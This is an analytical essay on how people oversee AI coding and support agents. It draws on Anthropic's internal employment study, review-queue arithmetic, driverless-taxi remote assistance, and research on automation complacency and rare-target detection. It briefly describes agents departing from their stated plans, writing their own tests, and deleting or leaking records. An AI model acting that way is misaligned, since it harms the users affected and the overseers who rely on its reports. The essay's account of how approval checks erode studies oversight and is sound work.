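Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to every employee hour seems to suggest much larger numbers of agents per person. Wilmers and colleagues studied the company from the inside, using employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. Whether the ratio means six agents per person depends on how they counted the hours.

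*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary by 박정환, explains how agent and employee hours were counted. Agent hours cover sessions that an employee started directly, including the time agents spend generating text and using tools. They also include subagents' hours but exclude waits of more than 30 minutes. The researchers calculated employee hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week.

A ratio of six therefore means 240 agent hours per employee per week. That could be six agents working a normal week or an average of 1.4 working around the clock, and some may be subagents that the employee never deals with. The research organisation's ratio of 19 is equivalent to about 4.5 agents working around the clock. These figures are compatible with the three or four sessions that developers at Microsoft described. The total amount of agent work is higher because the ratio leaves out fully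 autonomous agents, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, points out.

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention limits what the agents can produce.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of overload than it looks. In the example with a fan-out of 5, each agent works for 20 minutes in every 25, so it waits or receives attention 20% of the time. That share could rise to 80% because an employee has opened far more than five sessions, or because the employee started a single agent and went to a meeting. The median employee was spending 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

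### What a week's output would take to read

The time an employee would need to read everything their agents write is a better sign of the pressure on oversight. Wilmers and colleagues estimated this time by converting the agents' output into words and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026) gives the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
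|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not read all of the output even without sleeping. Ten hours of reading a week would cover about 2.4% of it. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reads about five. Anyone who tried to read every word would have a fan-out below one, because they could not keep up with even a single agent.

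Supervisors don't need to read every word, because much of the output consists of intermediate steps and a short test can replace many pages of reading. But checking is slower than reading. The estimate assumes 250 words a minute, which is a pace for ordinary prose, and someone looking for a mistake in a contract or a program has to go more slowly. A person in marketing could in principle read everything and still have most of the week left, while an engineer has to sample, rely on summaries or have machines do the checking.

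Employees had responded by doing more of what the study calls meta-work, such as planning for agents, reviewing their work and building dashboards to monitor them. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes this as 22% of employees' time, but the study counted sessions rather than time, using an automatic classifier to label a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Meta-work also includes both checking an agent's work and writing instructions for the next job, so it can increase without any increase in oversight.

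Junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9% between early 2025 and 2026, and from 21% of the technical workforce to 14%. The company tripled in size over the year, so the number of technical jobs still grew. Managers increasingly looked for judgement and the ability to work alone, which people need when they direct agents. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior staff.

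### More code, at the same rate of reversal

The volume of code is a clearer measure of how much there is to check. Commits (saved sets of code changes) per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The researchers tracked 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who did not, and found that adopters added much more code after they started using agents. They acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random. People may have started using them just as they took on projects that needed a lot of new code.

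*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* also examines whether the agents' code was worse. It compares code written by a person's agent with code that person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. It measures how much of the code people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed in bug fixes and how often they explicitly reversed a change. It reports no difference between the two in rates of deletion or reversal.

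The equal reversal rate is good evidence that agents don't fill a codebase with work that people immediately have to throw away. It is weaker evidence about escaped errors, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it. Engineers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and they may keep the awkward ones for themselves. Even at an equal rate, more code means more errors. An engineer who used to make 100 changes a month and reverse five would now make 510 and reverse about 26.

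The number of changes merged into the company's code each day rose even faster. Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 a day in May and writes that it was merging over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure appears to describe the busiest day. According to Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the company's chart shows around 1,000 merges on a weekday in January, about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. It is therefore safer to say that daily merges increased seventeenfold in eight months.

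If a careful check takes fifteen minutes, as in the earlier examples, 17,000 changes need 4,250 hours of checking. That would occupy about 530 people for eight hours every day, at a company with a little over 3,500 employees. Many changes are presumably small, and machines can check some of them, but people probably still could not examine most of them carefully.

The whole study calls for caution because Anthropic makes the product it studied and published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing. The newspaper also noted that the company could list on the stock market as soon as November. Anthropic's employees also have unusual access to AI and enthusiasm for it. The figures show how far delegation can go in such a company rather than what a restaurant software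 company with three founders should expect.

### Whether agents need to be busy

Hochstein, who writes about software failures, points out that the Anthropic paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent loses no wages while it waits, and leaving it idle may do little harm compared with approving bad work in a hurry. An idle agent still looks like waste, and one of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed called a delayed response "wasting my agent's time".

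A person may do better to run fewer agents than their fan-out, the number they can operate at once. Running five agents makes sense only if the fifth one's work is worth more than the attention it takes from the other four. A founder might reasonably run two agents, leave both waiting half the time and use that time to check their work. The founder could operate more agents, but may let fewer errors through with two.

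Idle agents do matter when somebody is waiting for the result. If a customer's booking page has crashed, a founder who leaves the agent's question unanswered for an hour prolongs the outage. But agents are bad at signalling which requests are urgent. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. The supervisor therefore has to interrupt other work to find out whether a request is urgent.

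### What a smaller team does to a review queue

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that review has become a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised programmers' productivity, but the firms' output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. This doesn't contradict the reversal rates at Anthropic, which describe code already in the product. Agents' code may need more correction during review and still be just as durable afterwards.

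Reviews can take longer because each one requires more work or because changes spend longer in a queue. The second effect depends heavily on how many people share the reviewing. If a lone reviewer is busy a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

*u*/(1 − *u*)

in units of the average review. At 50% busy, a change waits for one review-time on average. At 80% it waits for four, and at 95% for nineteen.

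Adding reviewers shortens the wait even if each stays just as busy. In the following figures, every reviewer is busy 80% of the time, so a team of five handles five times as much work as a single reviewer.

| Reviewers sharing one queue | Chance of having to wait | Average wait, in review-times | Average wait if a review takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.0 | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 71% | 1.8 | 27 minutes |
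| 3 | 65% | 1.1 | 16 minutes |
| 5 | 55% | 0.55 | 8 minutes |

A single difficult change holds up everything behind it when a team has only one reviewer. If there are five, the other four keep working through the queue, and a new change waits only when all five are busy. So if a team shrinks from five reviewers to one and cuts its workload in proportion, each change waits about seven times as long, even though the remaining reviewer is no slower or busier than before.

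Teams do not usually cut the workload when someone leaves, so changes wait longer for review. Suppose that three founders share a review queue, each review takes 15 minutes, and each founder is busy for 60% of the time they set aside for reviewing. A change waits a little over four minutes on average. If one founder leaves and the agents keep producing the same amount, the other two are busy 90% of the time, and the average wait rises to about 64 minutes. If all three had been busy 80% of the time, the remaining two would have 20% more work than they could do, and the queue would keep growing.

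The figures are based on the assumptions that changes arrive randomly and independently, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that reviewers take changes in the order they arrive. If every review took the same time, changes would wait half as long on average for a lone reviewer. Waits are longer when changes arrive in bursts, as they do when agents run overnight and leave a batch for reviewers in the morning.

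The calculation also assumes that any reviewer can take any change. The founders of the booking company each look after a different agent, so they have three queues with one reviewer each. When each founder is busy 80% of the time, a change waits four times as long as a review takes, compared with 1.1 times if any founder could review it. They could shorten the wait without working more by learning enough about one another's agents to share the reviewing.

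If agents stop until someone has reviewed their work, the review queue cannot grow without limit, because a waiting agent produces nothing new. The delay leaves agents idle instead, which may account for some of the waiting at Anthropic. If agents start other tasks while they wait, this limit no longer applies.

A lone reviewer can also shorten the queue by spending less time on each review. Cutting the average review from 15 minutes to 12 reduces the reviewer's load from 80% to 64% and the average wait from 60 minutes to about 21. The reviewer sees this benefit the same day, but the errors that longer reviews would have caught may take months to appear, and people may never trace them back to the shorter reviews.

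### The driverless taxi comparison

Driverless taxis seem an encouraging precedent, because their operators run far more machines per person than any software developer does. Waymo, the largest American operator, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. In 2023 Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi business, reported one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive at the time, Kyle Vogt, said its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time.

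The Cruise figures are reasonably consistent. If each car needs help 3% of the time, 20 cars keep an assistant busy 60% of the time, and 15 cars 45%. Assistants need the remaining time free so that they can respond quickly when a car blocks a junction. Waymo has more cars per assistant, so each car can get at most 2.3% of an assistant's time on average.

These ratios reflect how often cars request help. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, such as an unusual lane closure, it sends a question to an assistant, who replies with information or a suggestion, and the car continues to drive itself. The assistant does not watch 43 cars or check how well they drive. This is management by exception, and the ratio leaves out driving errors that the car doesn't detect, just as Garicano's formula leaves out silent errors at work.

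Other people notice many of those errors. Passengers complain, pedestrians film the cars, and American regulators require companies to report crashes. Waymo also spent years testing its cars with human drivers on board, so it had evidence of how the cars behaved before it removed the drivers. When the booking company's reservation agent shows one diner another's details, the only witness may be a diner who thinks little of it. The founders also have no comparable test record for their own mixture of prompts, data and tools.

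A remote assistant can often resolve a self-driving car's request in a few seconds by looking at the camera images, while someone reviewing an agent's change to fifteen files has to work out what the change was meant to do. A car that can't proceed on its own can also usually stop, which may hold up traffic but gives the assistant time to respond. A software agent can pause too if someone has set it up to do so, but it may already have sent emails or deleted records by the time a founder looks at its work.

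Waymo also benefits from having many assistants. If 70 assistants shared a single queue and were busy 90% of the time, the average request would wait only about 4% of the length of a call, under the same assumptions as before. If a lone founder were equally busy, the average request would wait nine times as long as a review takes. A small team therefore could not safely copy Waymo's ratio, even if its AI agents needed help no more often than Waymo's cars do.

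Even a large pool of supervisors depends on requests arriving independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first, and many did so at the same time. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the spike in requests created a backlog and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Agents that all rely on the same model or payment service can also fail together, and a small team may have only three people to respond.

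## Automation complacency and approval fatigue

People often check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, so a team can catch a smaller share of its agents' errors even as the agents improve. Automation complacency means checking a reliable machine less than its remaining errors warrant. Automation bias means following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Approval fatigue means approving an agent's requests with less and less scrutiny because there are so many.

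All of these could happen at the booking company in one week. After a month of faultless chats, one founder stops opening the reservation agent's logs, which is complacency if the agent still makes mistakes worth finding. Another shows automation bias by trusting the label "resolved" on a ticket and not reading the customer's last message, which says the problem is back. The third has approved forty harmless commands from the coding agent in an afternoon and approves the next one, which deletes a table of bookings, without reading it.

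These founders are not necessarily lazy. The one who stopped reading logs may have spent the time dealing with a restaurant whose bookings had vanished. Checking less is also not always complacent. Trust in a machine is justified if people reduce their checking in line with how many errors remain and how much harm those errors would do.

### When checking less is good sense

Suppose an agent is right 99.9% of the time. A founder who checks all its work will look at a thousand pieces, on average, for every error they contain, and may still overlook it. A check is worth making only if

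*pdL* > *c*,

where *p* and *d* are again the error rate and the detection rate, *L* is the loss if the error escapes and *c* is the cost of the check. If a check costs $20 of a founder's time and catches 80% of errors, the loss has to exceed $25,000. A wrong table reservation costs far less than that, so it makes sense not to check each one. Losing every restaurant's booking records could cost more, and the founder should still check a command that might delete them, even if the agent is just as reliable with such commands.

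The founder also needs evidence for the 99.9% figure. If *n* checks turn up no errors and the detection rate is *d*, the founder can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/(*nd*). Supporting a claim of 99.9% therefore takes 3,750 clean checks at a detection rate of 80%, or 7,500 at a rate of 40%. Three founders who together manage 120 checks a week would need about seven months to complete 3,750, and an update to the underlying model could make their evidence obsolete. Complacency is also hard to notice in oneself, because a founder who checks less carefully finds fewer errors and may conclude that the agent has improved.

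### Monitoring a reliable machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

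After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using the one with alternating reliability. For some people in the constant group, the routine was consistently poor, so the group had predictability in common rather than high reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and the difference disappeared. They were evidently able to spot the failures, but did so less often when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

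In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with practice alone. They also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. People in very small teams nearly always have competing tasks, since the founder who reviews code probably also answers customers and pays invoices.

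In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured what people gain and lose by using an imperfect aid. Eighty students did a flight simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their instruments never did.

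Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23.1% followed all six.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the twelve it got wrong. The aid would do more harm than good only if the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented.

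The students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, so overestimating its reliability does not explain their errors. Telling reviewers to be sceptical of their agents may therefore change what they believe more than how they check. The aid also did not make the work feel easier, and students who had it steered no better than those who did not. This suggests that complacent people do not always put the attention they save to good use elsewhere.

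### Why people miss rare errors

People also overlook rare things when no machine is helping them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for targets. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a similar pattern among specialists, who missed 30% of cancers when these were as rare as in ordinary screening and 12% of the same cancers when they were common.

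Detection can fall much further for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The common and rare items were different objects, so some of the gap may be due to how hard each one was to see.

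Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offered a more hopeful explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who seldom see a target get used to answering quickly, and may press "absent" even when they have seen one. Participants who could correct their last answer caught many of these slips. A founder might similarly benefit from having a minute to cancel an approved command. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn and list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at.

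*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It examines separately how well people can tell targets from non-targets and how much evidence they want before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change (0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true increase in the evidence people wanted may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

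If the same is true of people who review agents' work, a reviewer may look directly at an error and let it through because they want stronger evidence. Some of this caution is reasonable. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the odds that a given piece of work is correct rise from 9:1 to 99:1. A reviewer who considers false alarms and misses equally bad should then want evidence 11 times as strong before objecting. But if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, even slight evidence of an error is enough to justify an objection.

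Caruso and colleagues also found that people became more reluctant to report a target if they learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because the feedback reminded them that there was usually nothing to find. A founder who approves a hundred commands and sees nothing go wrong gets a similar reminder.

### Escaped errors as agents improve

If someone reviews every task, the share of tasks that end in an escaped error is *p*(1 − *d*), by the earlier formula. Suppose better agents make errors in 1% of tasks instead of 10%, but the people checking them catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. The share of tasks that end in an escaped error falls from 2% to 0.6%. If the team also takes on ten times as many tasks, the total number of escaped errors triples.

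| Situation | Tasks | Error rate | Detection rate | Escapes per task | Total escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents | 100 | 10% | 80% | 2% | 2 |
| Better agents, weaker checking | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Better agents, equally good checking | 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Better agents, no checking | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 10 |

Each booking is less likely to go wrong than before, but the founders have six failures to put right instead of two. They would still have only two if they had kept checking as well as before. Even with no checking, each booking would be less likely to go wrong than before, because the better agents make errors less often than errors used to get past the founders' checks.

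The 40% detection rate is an assumption. In the studies above, detection fell from 93% to 70% in the 2005 experiment, from 88% to 70% in mammography, from 97% to 59% with Skitka's aid and from 92% to 27% in the game. Halving is within that range, but none of these people were reviewing an agent's work. A team with the same hours as before would have only a tenth of the time for each task, so 40% may be optimistic. The calculation also counts every error equally. If better agents stop making small mistakes but still occasionally delete records, the harm could far more than triple.

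### How developers check coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers did four kinds of oversight work: they set an agent's permissions and standing instructions before it started (a priori control), worked out a plan with it (co-planning), monitored it in real time, and reviewed its work afterward (post hoc review). Passi and Singh also describe the last two.

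The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched an agent work, beyond glancing at its log. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code. One spent a lot of time understanding the code just to change something as small as a font size. When an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

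To save time, several of them treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." This works only if the agent follows the plan, and many of the agents described in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied did not.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people guaranteed that the tests captured what the designer wanted. That is hard to guarantee, especially when the agent also writes the tests. Others skimmed summaries or lists of changes, which can reveal a missing file but not a subtle mistake inside one.

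The last shortcut was trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer made the effort to check the code but may not have known what a mistake in Go looks like.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits necessary adaptations rather than lazy shortcuts, and some of the evidence supports this view. One developer was happy to let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on. Both matched their checks to the possible harm. But a developer who trusts an agent more in an unfamiliar programming language is relaxing checks where the risk is higher, with no experience of how often the agent goes wrong there and little chance of noticing when it does.

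The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study also didn't measure how many errors each shortcut missed, so it can't distinguish complacent shortcuts from sensible ones.

### Approving requests and interrupting work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

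Anthropic found that people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and more of them as the number of requests grew. This is more direct evidence of fatigue than a 97% approval rate, because an attentive user would also approve 97 out of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because a user may reject a safe plan if they prefer a different design.

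Many users also choose to skip some or all approval requests. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. Sixty-two per cent had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. People cannot catch a harmful command they never see. Anthropic published these figures to argue for an automated check in its own product, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

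Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

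This interpretation is plausible, since users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But the figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so some users may just have changed the settings to suit their preferences. People who kept using it for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start than those who gave up. And when an agent acts without asking, its user has more actions to interrupt.

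About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many were unrelated to catching errors, such as those from users who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, those users supplied context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

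A user who plans to intervene when necessary has to notice when that is. This is easy in a typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but harder in the longest ones, which by January 2026 ran for more than 45 minutes. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched that closely. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, but it can only ask about problems it recognises. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

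### Planted errors

Airports in many countries test baggage screeners by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The system tells screeners when they have found one, and in the United States those who miss too many have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system. Outsiders can't easily study how well it works because the performance data are classified.

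Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that all contained a T, and students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment, students searched for either of two letters, one of which made up 80% of the added targets. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller rise could be chance.

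Planting seems to work mainly by making people expect a particular target and look for its features. If the founders plant only functions that nothing calls, they may get better at finding those but not at finding leaked names.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, though it may be better than having one person screen alone.

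Planted errors also take up checking time. The three founders in the earlier example had time to check 120 pieces of work a week. If they planted one error for every five real pieces, as in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, they would have time for only 100 real pieces. Their detection rate would have to rise by a fifth, from 80% to 96%, for them to catch as many real errors as before. The larger of the two improvements in the letter experiment was about 12%.

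Planting fewer errors could still help a team measure its detection rate, because the team knows how many there were to find. If the founders catch 12 out of 20, their detection rate for errors of that kind is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. That estimate is imprecise, but most teams have none. Someone has to remove every planted error before it reaches a customer, and a founder working alone would need a tool or another agent to plant the errors without revealing where they are.

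### Fewer and weightier requests

A team can also reduce approval fatigue by having agents ask less often. Suppose a coding agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The founder sees a dangerous request about once every ten days. If fixed rules approve 95 harmless requests a day, the founder reviews only 50 requests in those ten days instead of 1,000. The dangerous one is still among them, and the founder can spend twenty times as long on each.

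The research on rare targets suggests that the founder would then catch more of the dangerous requests, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with decisions that seem to matter. Neither is a direct test, which would compare the errors that escape under many small requests with those that escape under a few large ones. The rules could also approve a dangerous request that the founder never sees. If the founder approves a whole plan instead of its individual steps, safety depends on the agent keeping to the plan. Anthropic argues for fewer requests but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

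### Being answerable for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. It probably matters what people are accountable for. If investors ask the booking company only how quickly it closes support tickets, the founders have a reason to close tickets quickly but not to read them.

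In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this remedy on experienced pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better, but that result came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots are also responsible for their passengers' lives every working day, so being held accountable by an experimenter may have added little. Accountability might make more difference to a founder whom nobody has ever asked about an agent's mistakes.

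## How self-managing teams check their own work

Reviews and approvals are planned checks. Colleagues also catch one another's errors informally, because they build on each other's work, overhear each other's plans and notice when something looks wrong. The formula for escaped errors counts only the planned checks. A self-managing team, which divides, checks and corrects its own work without a supervisor, depends heavily on the informal ones. Research on such teams began in British coal mines around 1950.

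### What mechanised mining broke up

Before mechanisation, a small group of miners did the whole job on a stretch of coal, and every member knew every stage. The longwall method replaced these groups with 40 to 50 men working along a much longer coal face in three shifts. One shift cut under the coal, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor and set roof supports, and the third moved the conveyor forward. Most men did a single task. Trist and Bamforth (1951) argued in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* that this destroyed the groups on which safety and productivity had depended. Their paper founded sociotechnical research, which studies how well a workplace's equipment and social organisation suit each other.

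The miners lost mutual adjustment, the ability to change their own work in response to a colleague's without going through a supervisor. By the time one shift found a badly set roof support, the man who had set it had gone home. They also lost shared responsibility for errors, because management now paid each group for its own task and left a supervisor to connect the tasks. According to Grote (2002), the new system's main fault was that workers affected by a disturbance did not coordinate directly with each other, as they lacked the competence and motivation.

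Some miners later re-formed the old kind of group under mechanised conditions. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces that used the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed a single group that rotated tasks and shifts and divided its pay equally.

| | 14 separate groups | One shared group |
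|---|---|---|
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | 0.5% or less |
| Cycles behind schedule | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Weeks without missing a cycle | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

The first row is the most informative about errors. Only 7 of the 32 percentage points had unavoidable causes, and the other 25 were work that one group had made for another. The men who shovelled coal focused on tonnage and worried little about how their roof supports would affect the next shift. That shift left used supports lying in the path of the cutting machine. The men who inherited these problems knew where they came from but didn't object, because management paid them for the extra work.

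### Doubts about the mining evidence

The comparison covers only two coal faces, and they differed in more than how the men organised themselves. Equal pay gave everyone in the shared group a reason to avoid making work for others, so the table can't separate the effects of working together and being paid together. Redesigns of this kind have generally raised productivity more when they also increased financial incentives. The shared group also had a thicker seam and better haulage. Trist and colleagues adjusted the output figures for the seam, but the 67% in the table isn't adjusted for haulage. They attributed the separate groups' haulage problems partly to those groups' own delays and partly to overdevelopment of the seam.

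The researchers also had reason to view the teams favorably. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) recalls that the National Coal Board, which ran the industry, had asked for a study comparing a successful mine with a struggling one, but that the researchers were not welcome at the coal face under the Board's sponsorship. They got in because Bamforth, a former miner, visited his old pit and returned with news of a successful experiment there. Trist remembers listening with excitement and hurrying to visit. The researchers therefore began with a success, and the miners who had chosen to work that way may have been unusually capable or friendly with one another.

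Historians have also questioned the story of decline. Allsop and Wray (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that miners' groups kept much of their autonomy even as payment systems and machinery changed, and finally lost it when full automation arrived with surveillance systems that let management see how the work was done. If they are right, new machinery does not by itself end mutual checking, and a team that adopts agents may have more choice about whether to keep it than the 1951 paper implies.

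### Correcting a deviation where it arises

*The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (Cherns, 1976) turned the mining research and its successors into rules for designing work. The most relevant rule covers variances, or departures from the expected standard. If a team cannot eliminate a variance, the people who first encounter it should control it as close as possible to where it arises, rather than pass it up the hierarchy. This is a reason not to leave all inspection to a separate department at the end, because by then other people have built on the fault and those who caused it have learned nothing from it.

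When the booking company's coding agent defines a function that nothing calls, the agent is closest to the fault and could catch it by searching for uses of the function before reporting that the change is finished. The founder who set the task is next closest, and the customer who presses a button that does nothing is last. But the principle of checking work as close to the fault as possible works only if whoever is closest can recognise the fault. If the agent has misunderstood what the function was for, it will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding. The founder, who knows what the restaurant asked for, is then the nearest useful check.

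Under a second rule, minimal critical specification, designers specify only what is strictly necessary and leave the method to the people who do the work. Giving an agent a goal and letting it choose the steps looks like an extreme case of this. The rule worked for miners who knew the whole job and would themselves suffer if the roof was bad.

Trist also describes a choice between two kinds of spare capacity. Redundancy of parts means having extra units that each do one job, while redundancy of functions means that each member can do several. The shared group of miners had redundancy of functions. Its men worked at 3.6 main tasks on average, compared with 1.0 in the separate groups. A founder who starts ten more support agents adds redundancy of parts. The company can handle more tickets, but no additional person understands both the tickets and the code that causes them.

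### What companies gained from autonomous groups

Wall, Kemp, Jackson and Clegg tested autonomous groups more rigorously in *Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups* (1986). They studied shop-floor employees at a British confectionery company that had organised a new factory around such groups, and compared them with employees in conventional jobs. They took measurements three times over 30 months. Employees in the autonomous groups were more satisfied with the work itself, and this lasted. Their satisfaction with things like pay and conditions rose only temporarily, and the researchers found no effect on motivation or individual performance. The company still became more productive, because it needed fewer supervisors.

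This is moderately good news for a small team. The groups took over much of their supervisors' work, and their measured performance did not suffer. But it didn't improve either, as the mining research would lead one to expect. None of these outcomes measures how often the groups caught errors, so a factory could maintain its output while shipping slightly more faulty boxes.

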